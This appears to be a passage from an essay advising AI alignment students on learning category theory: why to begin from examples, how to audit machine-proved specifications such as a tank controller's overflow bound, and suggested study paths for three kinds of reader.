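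Cook writes in *The mythology of category theory* that people have unrealistic expectations of category theory and believe it can deliver something for nothing, which makes students misjudge the effort involved. He quotes the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan, who calls it "straightforwardly useful stuff for some purposes in some fields" and says it also has a mythology that is mostly wishful thinking. Alignment students are especially prone to this mistake because the field's main concepts are still vague, and a very general theory seems to offer a way around that.

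Wentworth's test for new tools is a good way to avoid wasted study. The test is to keep a list of 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try each new tool on one of them. If a student has learned functors and natural transformations but can't say anything new about any problem on the list, it is probably time to study something else.

### Why examples come first

In *Soft question*, Hamilton (2024) asked an online forum of category theorists how they coped with having too many questions at once, and the discussion turned to how to learn the subject. Todd Trimble advised learning it "alongside whatever else you're trying to understand". He said he usually discovered what he needed to know while working on a specific problem, and couldn't tell in advance what that would be. John Baez pointed out that a beginner who takes this too literally can waste a lot of time on bad problems, and that the exercises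 in a good textbook are a safer choice.

Another participant, David Egolf, distinguished between studying the logical foundations first and starting with whatever makes the rest easier to learn. Egolf found the first order tempting but the second more practical. The two orders differ most for category theory, because it can serve as a foundation for much of mathematics but is very hard to appreciate without having seen that mathematics.

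The word "natural" is a good illustration. Take the plane, whose points are pairs (x, y), and call any function of the form ax + by a measurement. Measurements can be added and scaled just as points can, so the plane and its set of measurements have the same structure. But to match points with measurements, we have to choose axes. With the usual axes, the point (1, 0) corresponds to the measurement x. If we replace the second axis with the diagonal through (1, 1), the point (x, y) is x − y steps along the first axis and y steps along the diagonal, so (1, 0) now corresponds to the measurement x − y.

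Each point v gives a measurement of measurements, "evaluate at v", without any choice of axes. Eilenberg and Mac Lane defined natural transformations to make precise the difference between constructions that depend on such a choice and those that don't. A student who has struggled with a change of axes will see at once why the definition is useful. Without such an example, the student would have to memorise it as a condition about squares.

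A few people do learn better by starting from the general rule, and *Conceptual Mathematics* by Lawvere and Stephen Schanuel assumes much less background than most textbooks. But readers can easily be wrong about whether they learn this way, so anyone still confused after a few chapters should look for examples.

### When machines write the proofs

AI systems can now prove hard research theorems and write the proofs in a form that a computer can check, which changes what a person gains from learning any branch of mathematics. In her thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann argues that as machines search for more of the proofs, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to understand and audit carefully. The programme is funding software that helps them by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The goal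 is for a small team of people to steer and check the work of a much larger group of AI agents.

The tank controller discussed earlier shows what auditing involves. Its specification allows a tank that starts empty at most a 1% chance of overflowing within 24 hours. A controller that always leaves the outlet open meets this specification, but the tank never holds any water. The specification also allows a high risk of overflow over longer periods. If operators empty the tank every midnight and each day has an independent 1% chance of an overflow, the chance of at least one overflow in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%.

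A proof checker would not detect either fault, because the proofs are correct. To find the faults, an auditor needs to know some probability and what a water tank is for.

More elaborate specifications need the same attention. Ammann's examples include limits on the chance of harm compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. For a valve, "doing nothing" could mean leaving it where it is or shutting it, and a controller might pass under one reading and fail under the other. Most of the skill in auditing is noticing such ambiguities, and a student can practise it on any precise subject.

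A newcomer needs category theory to understand a specification or theorem written in its language. For example, an AI system might prove that combining access routes through a computer network is a lax functor. "Lax" means that there may be other routes besides the combined ones, and a reader who overlooks the word could repeat the mistake of the auditors who missed the route to account D.

Ammann's argument supports learning to read category theory more than learning to prove theorems with it, mainly for people whose colleagues write categorical specifications. AI also reduces the advantage of knowing category theory when transferring results between fields, since a system trained on most of the literature can search other fields for a relevant theorem. It also makes the language easier to learn late. A researcher who comes across an unfamiliar categorical definition can ask an AI system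 to restate it for ordinary sets and work out a small example, then check the example by hand, because a mistake in the restatement would be easy to miss.

Exercises are still worth doing. People learn to read definitions mostly by proving things with them, and the student who reviewed Pierce's book compared reading mathematics without doing it to writing code without running it. Baez credits much of his ability to the couple of dozen proofs a week he had to write for homework, and doubts he would have had the discipline to do that alone. Machines now make this work easier than ever to avoid, but a newcomer who has one do the exercises will be a poor judge of whether a definition is the right one, even if all the proofs are correct.

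AI systems may also become good at judging definitions. That would weaken the case for learning category theory to audit, and the case for most other mathematical training. This possibility is another reason not to plan a study programme that takes many years to become useful.

### Advice for three readers

Someone who hasn't decided what kind of alignment work to do shouldn't start with category theory. Programming, probability, linear algebra and a small machine learning project keep the most options open, and the project is a quick way to find out whether they like empirical work. To find out whether they like theory, they could read Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* and spend a weekend with the umbrella tables in Cartesian frames, working out which events the agent controls and what changes when they add a conditional policy. They could then read the definition of a morphism and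 see whether it makes anything clearer. Someone who enjoys the tables but gets nothing from the morphisms can still do good theoretical work.

Someone drawn to agent foundations needs probability up to conditional independence, some information theory and game theory, and enough logic to follow Löb's theorem. After that, it is better to choose one open problem than to work through a syllabus. Soares advises newcomers to MIRI's research to learn the basics, then study one topic in depth, and to drop any textbook that isn't helping. For category theory, this means learning categories, functors, natural transformations and products from the first chapters of a book such as Leinster's, doing the exercises, and leaving the rest until a paper requires it. Garrabrant's proof of the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets is worth working through early, because it shows how far one can get without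 categories. Fritz's work on Markov categories is a natural next step for people interested in abstraction, and Piedeleu and Zanasi's introduction covers the string diagrams it uses. When reading any categorical proof, it helps to write out the shortest version for ordinary sets or finite probabilities, which is sometimes just as short.

Someone joining a categorical project, such as the teams working on DOTS, should learn the subject properly and expect it to take a long time. *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory* by Brendan Fong and David Spivak, which is on Ammann's reading list, is a good place to begin because it starts from applications. Skill with a proof assistant, or knowledge of the systems being modelled, such as power grids or chemical plants, is almost as important. The theory teams already have plenty of category theorists, and someone has to notice when a model omits a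 relevant factor such as rain. A sensible first exercise is to write the thermostat and the room as lenses, compose them by hand, and check the result against the eight-step cycle before reading the general definition of a double category.
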